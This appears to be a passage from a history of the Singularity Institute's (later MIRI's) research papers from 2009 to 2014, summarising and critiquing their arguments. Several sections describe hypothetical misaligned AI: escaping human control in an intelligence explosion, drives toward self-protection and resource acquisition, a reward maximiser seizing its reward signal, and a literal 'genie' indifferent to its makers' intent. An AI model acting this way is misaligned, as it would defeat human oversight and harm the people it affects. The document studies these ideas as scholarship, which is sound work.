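Four of the papers cover most of the institute's argument. In Tokyo, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton told machine ethicists that their methods would not work for very powerful AI (*Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, 2009). Shulman wrote about competition between states (*Arms control and intelligence explosions*, 2009). In Munich, Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if software turned out to be the last obstacle to AI (*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, 2010). Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár asked whether intelligence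 has a simple explanation (*How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, 2010).

Kaj Sotala spoke in Bellaterra on three factors that mislead people about the safety of advanced AI, and in Munich on how a harmless AI might become a threat to civilisation. Joshua Fox and Shulman presented "Superintelligence does not imply benevolence", also in Munich.

Extended abstracts for Munich were due by 7 May 2010, five months before the conference, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies* (2010). The organisers therefore did not need full papers to choose the talks. It is unclear whether anyone refereed the longer texts before publication in the proceedings, or what reviewers saw for the two 2009 conferences.

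| Paper | Authors' status | Conference | Length | What reviewers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and colleagues on machine ethics | Shulman on the institute's staff; Jonsson and Tarleton Visiting Fellows | Tokyo, October 2009 | 3 pages | Unclear |
| Shulman on arms control | Staff | Probably Bellaterra, July 2009 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shulman and Sandberg on software | Staff; Sandberg at FHI | Munich, October 2010 | 8 pages | Extended abstract |
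| Salamon and colleagues on intelligibility | Salamon and Rayhawk at the institute; Kramár at Harvard and a Visiting Fellow of the institute | Munich, October 2010 | 5 pages and references in a later copy | Extended abstract |

Shulman wrote in 2010 that he had presented at the previous year's European conference, and the paper he presented was probably the arms control paper. Its authorship is also uncertain, because some people cite it as by Shulman and Stuart Armstrong.

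Most people today read copies that carry MIRI's name, which the institute did not adopt until 2013. The copies of the machine ethics and intelligibility papers are both marked as containing "minor changes". The intelligibility copy also cites a manuscript with an access date of August 2012, nearly two years after the Munich conference. These copies are a good guide to the arguments made in 2009 and 2010, but not to the exact wording. The job titles in them are also unreliable. The machine ethics copy lists Shulman as a Visiting Fellow, although he held the paid post of Research Fellow.

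### Machine ethics for agents stronger than people

In 2009, machine ethicists were mostly thinking about the next generation of robots, which would be more independent than existing machines but less capable than people. Shulman and colleagues accepted this as a reasonable picture of the near future, but argued that it would no longer hold if somebody built a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field.

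They borrowed a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. A situation-action machine follows rules for responding to particular stimuli. A choice machine has a utility function that scores possible outcomes, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. For example, a care robot with a rule to call a nurse whenever a patient cries out will look after patients well in a staffed hospital, even though it has no representation of their welfare. With no staff around, it will just keep calling. A choice machine that valued the patient's welfare could look for another way to help.

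Designers can rely on simple rules as long as the robot's surroundings stay much the same. Shulman and his co-authors listed four assumptions of this kind and explained why each might fail:

- People design the agent, and it cannot alter its own architecture. An AI that can rewrite itself would need goals that it does not want to replace.
- People stay more powerful than the agent, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. An AI that could impose its preferences by force would have to want what humanity wants for its own sake.
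- Engineers can test the agent in conditions close to those of real use. As an AI becomes more capable, its knowledge and incentives change, and goals that made it behave well in early tests might later lead to catastrophe.
- Development is gradual and people supervise it. An intelligence explosion might leave the AI free to act on whatever goals it had at the time.

They concluded that designers would need to build something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflected humanity's. They did not explain how to do this, and they noted that people cannot discover the causes of their moral intuitions by introspection.

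Most of the argument was Yudkowsky's. Shulman and his co-authors cited his Oxford chapter for three of the four problems, and he had largely covered the other in 2001, when he warned designers not to count on holding an AI in check by force. The comparison with machine ethics was new. They used the field's own term, "artificial moral agents", and cited researchers in or close to the field for three of the assumptions. Muehlhauser recommended much the same approach a year and a half later. They cited nobody for the assumption that people would stay in control, which matters most to the argument.

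The weakest premise, which gets only one sentence, is that a powerful AI must have humanity's complete values. If designers get the values slightly wrong, a choice machine will carry the mistake into every new situation, and it will be good at achieving its goals. Designers might do better to limit what the AI can do or make it accept correction. Yudkowsky had included safeguards of this kind in his CEV essay. Three pages left little room for alternatives, but the paper could have presented its solution as one option rather than as a necessity.

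### Rivalry between states

Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI research and allow time to make intelligent machines safe. Believers in the singularity had replied that countries would compete and regulation would fail, and some compared this expected failure to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how far the comparison held. The institute had previously shown little interest in regulation, which Yudkowsky had marked with a minus sign in 2001.

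He returned to the subject with Armstrong in an extended abstract (Shulman and Armstrong 2011). They argued that an intelligence explosion could speed up all military research at once. If research became a hundred times faster, for example, a country with a three-month lead would gain 25 years of ordinary progress before its rivals began to catch up, and it might be able to disarm them safely. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect the main danger to come from battlefield robots, because a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

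Leads of that length are common. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the United States even though its spies had infiltrated the American project.

A race would also make accidents more likely. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and their informal calculations suggested it was extremely unlikely. Political leaders therefore never had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious risk of human extinction, but with AI they might. Because the winner would get most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger, each country would have a reason to take more risk than was good for the world. The most optimistic or careless countries would tend to move ahead.

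Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had more to gain from an AI treaty than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would therefore have to watch those people and computers very closely in every participating country. Sanctions would also come too late against a country that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion. They suggested that a power with an early lead in AI might use it to enforce safety rules on everybody else. This would give the world time to slow down, but everyone would have to trust that power.

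For the full paper, they planned a mathematical model in which the risk of disaster depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development time, how much speed a team gains by accepting more risk, and how strongly the competitors want the first AI to be safe.

Shane Legg had already cited the race in 2008 to argue that the institute's strategy would fail. Shulman's contribution was to treat it as a problem for governments and to compare it with arms control, which had a historical record to learn from.

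The argument depends most on the leading country keeping its technology to itself, and the history of nuclear weapons is poor evidence that it could. Soviet spies shortened the American lead, and a computer program is much easier to copy than a bomb factory. Shulman and Armstrong recognised the problem and planned to compare how fast the leader grows with how fast technology spreads. A reader asked whether companies might race each other, and gave IBM as an example. If they did, a treaty between states would have to control private laboratories as well as government ones.

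### If software is the last obstacle

Shulman and Sandberg began with an argument that prominent AI researchers had used to predict that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Computers more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within several decades, and researchers would probably write the software within another two.

Sandberg summarised the talk on his blog the next day. In *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), he explained that critics usually attack the second step, because having a fast computer does not tell anyone how to program it. He thought they had a point. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often helped more.

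He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to run one after another, so ten thousand people working for a year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years.

Shulman and Sandberg saw late software as a reason for concern. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so the first AI would have far more computing power available than it needed. Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang".

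A made-up example shows how large the overhang could be. Suppose that a project can just afford enough hardware to run one human-level AI, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. If the software is ready at once, the project can run one AI now, two after 18 months and four after three years. If the software takes another 15 years, there will have been ten doublings:

$$2^{15/1.5} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

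The same budget then pays for about a thousand AIs on the first day, or for fewer running much faster. Doubling every two years instead would give only about 180. But 18 months is not an extreme choice, since the billionfold growth that Sandberg mentioned implies a doubling every 16 months.

An early AI would therefore lead to a slower intelligence explosion, limited at first by hardware growth, while a late AI would lead to a sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue consistently for an explosion that was both late and smooth. He considered a late, sudden explosion especially dangerous because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever built them first would have strong reasons to neglect safety.

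Sandberg suggested several ways to reduce the danger but was not confident in any of them. Governments could slow the growth of hardware, but he doubted that anyone would want to. Institutions could prepare for a late breakthrough, but people would not spend much on protection against something that seemed unlikely. He thought it might help to speed up whole brain emulation, the proposed simulation of a human brain in software, because researchers could do so immediately by improving scanning technology. But if the neuroscience took too long, the hardware overhang would apply to emulations too.

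The hardware argument and the idea that people could copy an AI and run it at high speed both predated the paper. Its new contribution was to accept the critics' view of software and show that, if they were right, the transition would be more dangerous.

Sandberg said that AI research is slow because extra researchers help very little. If so, a thousand AI researchers should not help much either, which is a problem for the argument. Running one AI faster would help more, because it could have its insights sooner, but it would still have to wait for experimental results.

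The claim that an early explosion would be slow is also doubtful, because an AI might improve its own software and get more out of its existing hardware. Sandberg himself thought that software had often mattered more than hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this possibility and notes that such an explosion could be especially rapid because nobody would have to manufacture new chips.

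### Whether intelligence has a simple explanation

Salamon and her colleagues thought that many disagreements about the future of AI came from different views on how "intelligible" intelligence is. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had suggested that human-level AI was waiting for a few conceptual breakthroughs, like those of Einstein or Maxwell. Others compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tricks for separate tasks. Salamon and her colleagues called intelligence more intelligible the closer McCarthy's view was to the truth.

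They expected that if intelligence is highly intelligible, human-level AI would arrive through a breakthrough and with little warning. Very capable AIs would then have a large advantage over people in designing better ones, so progress could become very fast past the human level. But people might also understand the design well enough to build an AI that was demonstrably safe. If intelligence is instead a collection of tricks, progress should be slower, but the resulting systems would be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

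The paper first looked at evidence from mathematics. Given infinite data and computing power, a program of fewer than 100 lines can learn to predict any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor. This suggests that general learning has some simple structure, but, as the paper acknowledged, it leaves open whether a program can do anything similar on a real computer. The paper also discussed the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learning method can do better than others only if its guesses suit the world it is in. A general intelligence can therefore exist only if many different problems have something in common.

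Their other evidence came from biology, human culture and the history of AI. Larger brains are associated with greater intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, so it may evolve fairly easily once an animal has a nervous system. The evidence from culture and AI was mixed. People have gained a lot from general methods such as science and markets, but also from particular inventions such as potato farming and plastics. AI researchers have used both general frameworks and special tricks.

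Salamon and her co-authors concluded that intelligence may be relatively intelligible and that AI progress may therefore be relatively abrupt. They described the evidence as "extremely preliminary" and suggested research that might improve it, such as more work on animal intelligence.

The paper identified a single question on which predictions about the speed of AI progress depend and showed what evidence would help answer it. This made it more useful than another round of the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson would have been. Almost all the evidence came from other people's research.

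The weakest step in the paper's argument is inferring a sudden breakthrough from a simple explanation of intelligence. The evidence about brains suggests that adding more of the same structure makes an animal more intelligent. If AI works the same way, it could improve gradually as people add hardware, contrary to the paper's argument. A simple method also need not produce a transparent AI. The training methods for today's large language models are fairly simple to describe, but researchers still struggle to explain how a trained model reaches its answers.

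The other three papers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion largely from earlier writers. In a 2010 survey, Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of how one could occur, and Yudkowsky later quoted him in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Philosophers still dispute the idea. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that it depends on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that leading philosophical defences of it fail.

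### Reports outside the conferences

The institute also put out reports on its own website in 2010, all of them grey literature. Tarleton rewrote CEV for readers in machine ethics. Shulman wrote about Omohundro's theory of AI drives, and four authors including Salamon and Rayhawk wrote about the economics of software minds.

In the report *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked what would happen if some brain emulations were willing to be deleted for the good of a group. He called such a group a superorganism.

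An employer could save a copy of an emulated worker at its most alert, run the copy for a short task, delete it and start again with a fresh one. Shulman thought this could multiply productivity several times. A superorganism could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that wanted to survive would refuse to be deleted, and in a competitive market they would lose work to those that agreed. Superorganisms might eventually make up most of the population.

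Countries would face similar pressure. Shulman imagined a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population. Ordinary individuals would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead with copies and might regard the losses as normal.

He thought the same loyalty could help keep the peace. Rival superorganisms could form joint inspection teams and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they could not take secrets home. This might make treaties enforceable between countries that did not trust each other. The same loyalty could equally support a permanent dictatorship, with a loyal copy watching each citizen.

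Shulman relied heavily on Hanson's earlier work for the economics, including the prediction that cheap copies would drive wages down to the cost of running a copy. The argument about self-sacrifice was his own. To show that some people would accept deletion, he cited a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. This is weak support, as Shulman partly recognised, because the philosophers were not asked about dying so that a sibling copy could go on working. But a few willing people would be enough for his argument if employers could copy them without limit.

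The larger difficulty is that his argument works only if governments can't or won't ban the practice. He argued that a country with a ban would fall behind economically, perhaps within weeks. This claim depends on Hanson's estimate that an emulation economy could double every few weeks, which nobody can test.

### Who used the papers

As of October 2026, it is uncertain how often other scholars have cited the four conference papers, but some early signs were discouraging. Eden and three other editors were preparing a book on the singularity, and their reading list, *References* (2010), includes Salamon's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit and an online essay by Yudkowsky, but none of the four papers. Some entries date from the week after the Munich conference, so the editors may have had no proceedings to cite for the 2010 papers, but the two 2009 papers had been available for longer. Even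 Shulman and Armstrong left the 2009 arms control paper out of their references in 2011.

*International cooperation AI arms race*, on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, cites the arms control paper on whether private developers could hide from government surveillance. The Center is a research group with concerns similar to the Institute's, so the citation shows that the paper was useful to people who already worried about AI, but not that it had reached anyone new.

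The superorganisms report got little attention, even from the institute's own readers. In *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a LessWrong user wondered why Hanson never mentioned it, although he was writing about many of the same ideas. The user was about to complain on Hanson's blog again, then noticed that nobody had posted or discussed the report on LessWrong either.

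## Edited volumes, journals and the work with Oxford, 2011–2014

In early 2012 the Singularity Institute announced that its Research Fellows and Research Associates (outside researchers affiliated with it) had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than they had published in all earlier years combined. The LessWrong post *Three new papers on AI risk* lists five publications for 2000–2011 and eight "so far" for 2012.

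### Counting the publications

Yudkowsky wrote four of the first five: the Springer chapter on general intelligence, the two Oxford chapters of 2008, and a 2011 conference paper on why a good future depends on AI having complex, human-like values. Daniel Dewey, a Research Associate, presented the fifth at the same conference. He argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal would have reason to seize control of the signal, and instead proposed agents that learn what to value.

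None of the institute's five peer-reviewed publications is a journal article. They are book chapters and conference papers, which editors and referees also review. Muehlhauser was therefore right in March 2011, when the institute had only the three chapters, that it had published nothing in established journals. The list leaves out all the papers that staff and fellows gave at the philosophy conferences of 2009 and 2010, so the institute apparently did not regard them as peer-reviewed.

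Eight papers appeared in 2012, as forecast, but four of them were conference papers that had not been on the list. They replaced four that, according to a later update to the post, slipped to 2013 or beyond because of "the endless delays of the academic publishing world". The delayed papers included the institute's two main statements of its case, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) on the intelligence explosion and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) on machine ethics.

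| Appeared | Authors and subject | Link to the institute | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky on general intelligence | Staff | Edited book (Springer) |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky on AI risk and on biases (two chapters) | Staff | Edited book (Oxford) |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky on complex values | Staff | Conference on artificial general intelligence |
| 2011 | Dewey on learning values | Associate | Same conference |
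| 2012 | Shulman and Bostrom on evolution and AI | Shulman on staff | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| 2012 | Sotala on digital minds and on merged minds (two articles) | Associate, then staff | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* |
| 2012 | Yampolskiy and Fox on safety engineering | Fox an associate | *Topoi* |
| 2012 | Armstrong and Sotala on AI predictions | Sotala newly on staff | Beyond AI conference |
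| 2012 | Dewey (one paper) and Hibbard (two) on the design of agents | Associates | Conference on artificial general intelligence |
| 2013 | Muehlhauser and Salamon; Muehlhauser and Helm | Staff | *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| 2013 | Yampolskiy and Fox on human-like models of AI | Fox an associate | *Singularity Hypotheses* |
| 2014 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI | Yudkowsky on staff | *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* |
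| 2014 | Muehlhauser and Bostrom on Friendly AI | Muehlhauser on staff | *Think* |

Half of the 2012 publications were journal articles, the institute's first. But the growth came mostly from authors outside its offices, and finding them was the main reason its shortage of writers had eased. The update lists four staff publications for 2012, as many as in all earlier years combined. Three of the four are by Kaj Sotala, whom the institute hired only late in the year, and when it first drew up the list, it did not count his two journal articles as staff work. Without him, Shulman's article with Bostrom is the only staff publication that actually appeared in 2012.

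### How *Singularity Hypotheses* came about

Three of the delayed chapters were for the same book, which Amnon Eden edited with the philosophers James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Eden had run the conference tracks where the institute gave papers in 2009 and 2010. The book came out in a Springer series that presents open scientific problems to educated non-specialists.

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues wanted to turn talk about a singularity into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". They gave contributors fifteen questions. Some were about evidence, such as what exactly is supposed to be accelerating and how to measure it. Others were about what conditions an intelligence explosion would need, how likely one was, and whether anything could refute the hypothesis.

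In the publisher's blurb for *Singularity Hypotheses*, reproduced in a bookseller's listing, the editors say they "invited prominent computer scientists" and other thinkers. A newcomer with a good proposal could evidently contribute too. In a note to *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, Muehlhauser thanked someone called Kevin for suggesting in February that he send the editors an abstract. This was presumably February 2011, before he had joined the institute or published anything in philosophy, since the editors had the abstract on their website by November of that year.

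Preprints of both his chapters were online by the end of March 2012. The book that Eden and colleagues edited has a 2012 copyright, but Springer did not publish the hardcover until 13 April 2013, more than two years after Kevin's suggestion. Because the preprints were free, the last year of delay made little difference to readers.

The editors called both the essays and the commentaries printed with them peer-reviewed. Of the nineteen essays that follow the editors' overview, seventeen have at least one commentary, and the book has 21 commentaries in all. Robin Hanson responded to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Jordi Vallverdú to Muehlhauser and Helm, and Colin Allen, who had co-written a leading book on machine ethics, to Yudkowsky.

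The institute supplied four chapters, according to MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013). Yudkowsky's was a shortened version of his 2008 Oxford chapter, and the institute had not counted it among its new publications. Yudkowsky and Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, also each replied to one of the six essays in the book's part on scepticism. Yudkowsky answered Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, who doubted that technology would keep accelerating. Anissimov answered Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors, who called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning based on faith.

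This was closer to the outside criticism that Muehlhauser had wanted in 2011 than anything the institute had published before, although most of the replies are only a page or two long. The editors also collected readers' comments on their blog, which was also called *Singularity Hypotheses*. One reader, the software executive David Wood, thought that the contributors often wrote "right past each other". Most of the comments are warm endorsements, and not all come from disinterested people. The sociologist Ted Goertzel wrote that many of the sceptics "demolish straw men". His son, Ben Goertzel, co-wrote one of the essays on the opposing side.

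### The case for an intelligence explosion, and Hanson's reply

In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously.

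They considered experts' forecasts unreliable, so for the first claim they looked at what might speed research up, such as cheaper hardware, larger datasets and better knowledge of the brain, and at what might slow it down, such as computer chips ceasing to improve or society collapsing. The second claim rests on the advantages an AI would have as software. People could run it on more or faster hardware, copy it in minutes and edit its code, and its copies could share a single goal. Nobody can do this with a human brain, so an AI that equalled a human researcher would soon surpass one.

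For the third claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon used Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. An AI without a stable goal that included what people value might destroy those things as a side effect of pursuing something else. They therefore wanted the world to solve the problem of goals before it built much more capable AI. They preferred a transparent design with a clearly defined utility function to systems copied from the brain or produced by artificial evolution, which might have no obvious place to specify a goal.

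The argument depends on every claim in it being true, and the terms "substantial" and "good" are vague. If each of the first two claims has a probability of one half, an explosion this century has a probability of one quarter. That would still be alarming, but a reader who puts each claim at one in ten gets one in a hundred. The chapter was a survey, and Muehlhauser and Salamon did not claim to have discovered most of the arguments. Its merit was to collect them in one place with references, which Muehlhauser had said the institute needed. While the chapter was under review, he asked LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. One reader called it one of the clearest and best-argued papers on the subject and said it had improved considerably since earlier drafts, but Karnofsky was not persuaded.

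Hanson did not dispute the forecast in his reply, which a LessWrong user later copied in full in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He thought Muehlhauser and Salamon had described a very old problem as if it were new. Humanity's power has grown over the long run, and faster after each of a few great transitions, such as those to farming and industry. Values have also changed, and faster when power grew faster. People therefore live to see more change than their ancestors did, and overlap with younger generations who are more powerful than they are and want different things. To make the point, Hanson quoted one of the chapter's passages about the danger of machines, replacing "machines" and "AI" with "descendants".

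Hanson wrote that parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success, but that Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted certainty and were willing to hold back progress until they had it. He called this "value totalitarianism", comparing it to rulers sacrificing economic growth to keep political control. For the plan to work, he wrote, a transparent type of AI would have to be among the first and most efficient types. Then either every team would have to choose good values, or the first successful team would have to choose them and stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and feared the concentration of power that even an attempt would require, but he concluded that the idea deserved a place among the options.

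The user who copied out the reply objected that calling something a descendant does not make it one. People could call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus their child, but nobody would conclude that they should treat it like one. The same user denied that giving an AI friendly values was brainwashing. Designers have to choose some design, so unfriendly values would also be brainwashing if friendly ones were. A commenter added that children have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. If Hanson thought that AI would be no different, he was disagreeing about a fact, which renaming the problem could not settle.

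These objections convincingly rebut the comparison with children, because children inherit human brains and grow up among people. They do not answer Hanson's practical point that a team that solves the problem of goals has made only its own AI safe, and somebody must still stop the careless teams. Legg had said much the same to Yudkowsky in 2008, and Shulman had considered using an early lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. Muehlhauser and Salamon's preference for transparent designs has also aged badly, since researchers now train the most capable AI systems instead of writing out their goals in code.

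Hanson's better-known disagreement with the institute was about speed. In a typical "local" explosion, a small team finds one great improvement in the software of a single AI system, which quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) ranked Hanson among the most informed critics of that idea. Hanson left this disagreement out of his printed reply, so readers of the book did not see his strongest objection to the second claim.

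### Why it is hard to say what people want

Muehlhauser and Helm tried to show why programming an AI with the right moral theory would fail to give it good goals. They asked the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will ask for a set of moral principles and then enforce them, exactly as stated, throughout the universe.

A reader who believes that pleasure is the only good might ask for as much of it as possible. The genie could then fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience. It could minimise suffering by killing everyone, or satisfy people's desires by rewiring their brains to want only what was easy to supply. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a very capable AI to be like the genie, powerful enough to find solutions that nobody had thought of and so literal that it would not reject the ones nobody intended.

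They then used psychology to explain why people are bad at stating their own values. In an experiment published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked for reasons. Most participants did not notice, and they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Neuroscientists had also found signs that several systems in the brain assign value to actions in different ways and can conflict. A person may therefore have no single list of values for a programmer to copy.

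Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favoured theories on which an AI should pursue what people would want under better conditions, as in CEV. Their evidence also counts against these theories, because if people's desires are as confused as the experiments suggest, the result of improving them may depend heavily on the order and method of improvement. They knew of this difficulty and cited two articles by David Sobel, the philosopher whom Yudkowsky had given up reading. Someone at the institute now had to engage with Sobel's work because the paper was for an academic editor.

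Richard Loosemore, who had co-written another essay in the book, attacked this kind of thought experiment in a 2014 paper called "The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip". He argued that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would surely understand that people who ask for happiness do not want their brains rewired, and that a system which knew this and went ahead anyway would be too incoherent to be dangerous. People at MIRI answered that an AI might understand what its makers had meant and have no reason to care, because it acts on the goal they gave it. The reply is logically sound, but it leaves open whether engineers would ever build an AI whose goal was so separate from its understanding. The thought experiment cannot settle this, because Muehlhauser and Helm stipulated that the genie would be literal.

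Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and former Visiting Fellow, and Joshua Fox, a Research Associate, wrote the institute's remaining chapter. They argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so comparing a future AI to a person will usually mislead. The chapter is one of two essays in the book with no printed reply.

Their article in *Topoi*, a philosophy journal, was more practical. They rejected rights for machines and attempts to make an AI safe merely by restricting what it does, and called for a new science of "safety engineering" for systems that would keep human-friendly values while improving themselves. Although Yudkowsky had come out against regulation a decade earlier, they wanted review boards to oversee AI research, and considered research on general AI unethical unless someone had designed the safety in advance. A reader on LessWrong asked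 who would make sure that the boards were trustworthy, and warned that restrictions would help less scrupulous researchers build general AI first.

### Papers written with Oxford

Shulman and Bostrom's article, "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?", was the most technical product of the work with FHI. Several writers had argued that AI must be feasible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do at least as well.

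The catch is what Shulman and Bostrom called an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets. We therefore seem to learn nothing about the difficulty from the fact that it evolved on ours.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for ways around this objection. One is to change how observers reason about their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers who actually exist, and the objection still partly holds. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Intelligent life is more common if it evolves easily, so their own existence is evidence that it does, and the objection disappears. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

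The timing of evolution supplies other evidence. Imagine that intelligence requires $n$ hard steps, each of which would normally take far longer than the time $T$ for which a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps succeed, they will on average be spread evenly, with a gap of

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

between one and the next. With a habitable period of five billion years and four hard steps, the average gap is a billion years. These figures are only an illustration, but nervous systems first appeared roughly 600 million years ago. The whole path from the first nervous systems to humans was thus shorter than one average gap, and is unlikely to have contained several hard steps. Evolution could still have been extremely lucky earlier on, for example in producing complex cells, but AI researchers do not have to repeat that part.

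Learning and problem-solving also evolved separately in animals as distantly related as crows and octopuses, evidence that Salamon and colleagues had already used in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument moderately or not at all, depending on which assumption is right. Even if the argument works, it shows that AI is possible but not when it will be built. Evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so researchers may need shortcuts that nobody has found.

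Shulman is the first author, which usually indicates the larger share of the writing. The two assumptions come from the literature on observation selection effects, a subject on which Bostrom had written a book. The pair published again in 2014, in *Global Policy*, on selecting embryos for intelligence. Before these articles, according to Muehlhauser, Shulman had mostly appeared in the acknowledgements of papers.

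Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" for a reference book, and it covers more ground. It begins with a bank that uses a machine-learning program to approve mortgages. The program rejects black applicants more often, although it is never given their race. If it is a complicated neural network, nobody may be able to find out why. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that people should be able to inspect and predict software that takes over human decisions, and to hold someone responsible for it, as they expect to with officials. They presented this as a problem for the near future, and it has since become a large field of research.

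They then asked when a machine would matter morally for its own sake. On their view, two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon and whether they were born or built. This leads to strange questions, such as whether a digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain should serve a two-year prison sentence in calendar time or in the time it experiences. They turned to superintelligence only in the last part, where they warned against building in present moral views, since past societies accepted slavery and ours may be making equally serious mistakes.

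That last part is close to what Yudkowsky had written since 2001, and the section on moral status fits Bostrom's interests, but the authors did not say who drafted what. The institute listed the chapter for 2012 and then for 2013, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2014. That year, *Think*, a philosophy magazine for general readers, printed Muehlhauser and Bostrom's short article "Why We Need Friendly AI".

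The division of labour is clearer in a study of predictions about AI. Researchers at the institute had collected the predictions, and Sotala analysed them with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. They tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that they kept 257 predictions and found no substantial tendency to do this. According to a summary by Anders Sandberg of FHI, over a third of the forecasters expected AI in 16 to 25 years, whatever their age.

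This finding is more damaging to forecasters than the original suspicion. If people have for decades given the same figure of about twenty years, many of them have already been wrong, and a new forecast of twenty years deserves little trust. The finding also supported Muehlhauser and Salamon's decision not to rely on experts. But the sample includes only people who chose to predict publicly, and they may differ from researchers who did not.

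FHI also held a "Winter Intelligence" conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed the participants. The median answer among the 35 who responded gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2050, although people who attend such a conference are not a random sample of experts. In December 2012 FHI hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, along with a meeting on the effects of such AI. Three of the Research Associates' papers in the 2012 count, one by Dewey and two by Bill Hibbard, come from its proceedings. Hibbard also won the prize for the best safety paper there, but the institute sponsored the prize and he was one of its associates, so the award was not independent recognition.

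Oxford gave the institute a respected co-author and a place to meet AI researchers. In return, FHI got ideas and labour, often from people who were not credited as authors. The best-known example is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He is its only author, but he thanks Shulman and Yudkowsky, among many others, in the acknowledgements.

### Who read the papers

The citations in *Superintelligence* are also a small test of the argument about journals and websites. Bostrom cites the refereed work, including Yudkowsky's Oxford chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey and his own article with Shulman, as well as reports that the institute had published only on its website, such as Shulman's on superorganisms. He discusses CEV, the 2004 essay with the odd vocabulary and no references, at greater length than any of the institute's other texts. He explains it, defends it against objections and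 compares it with alternatives.

So a book from Oxford University Press could discuss a web essay in detail. But Bostrom had known Yudkowsky for years and advised the institute, so he did not need to see CEV in a journal to think it was worth reading. Muehlhauser had been worried about academics like Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who had no such connection, and Bostrom's example doesn't show whether they would read an essay that no journal had published.

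As of October 2026, it is uncertain how the citation totals for these chapters and articles compare with those for CEV and *Creating Friendly AI*. Even exact figures would need careful comparison, because the web texts appeared eight to thirteen years earlier and the subjects differ. A chapter on the ethics of AI in a Cambridge handbook will be cited by people writing about mortgage software who have no interest in an intelligence explosion.

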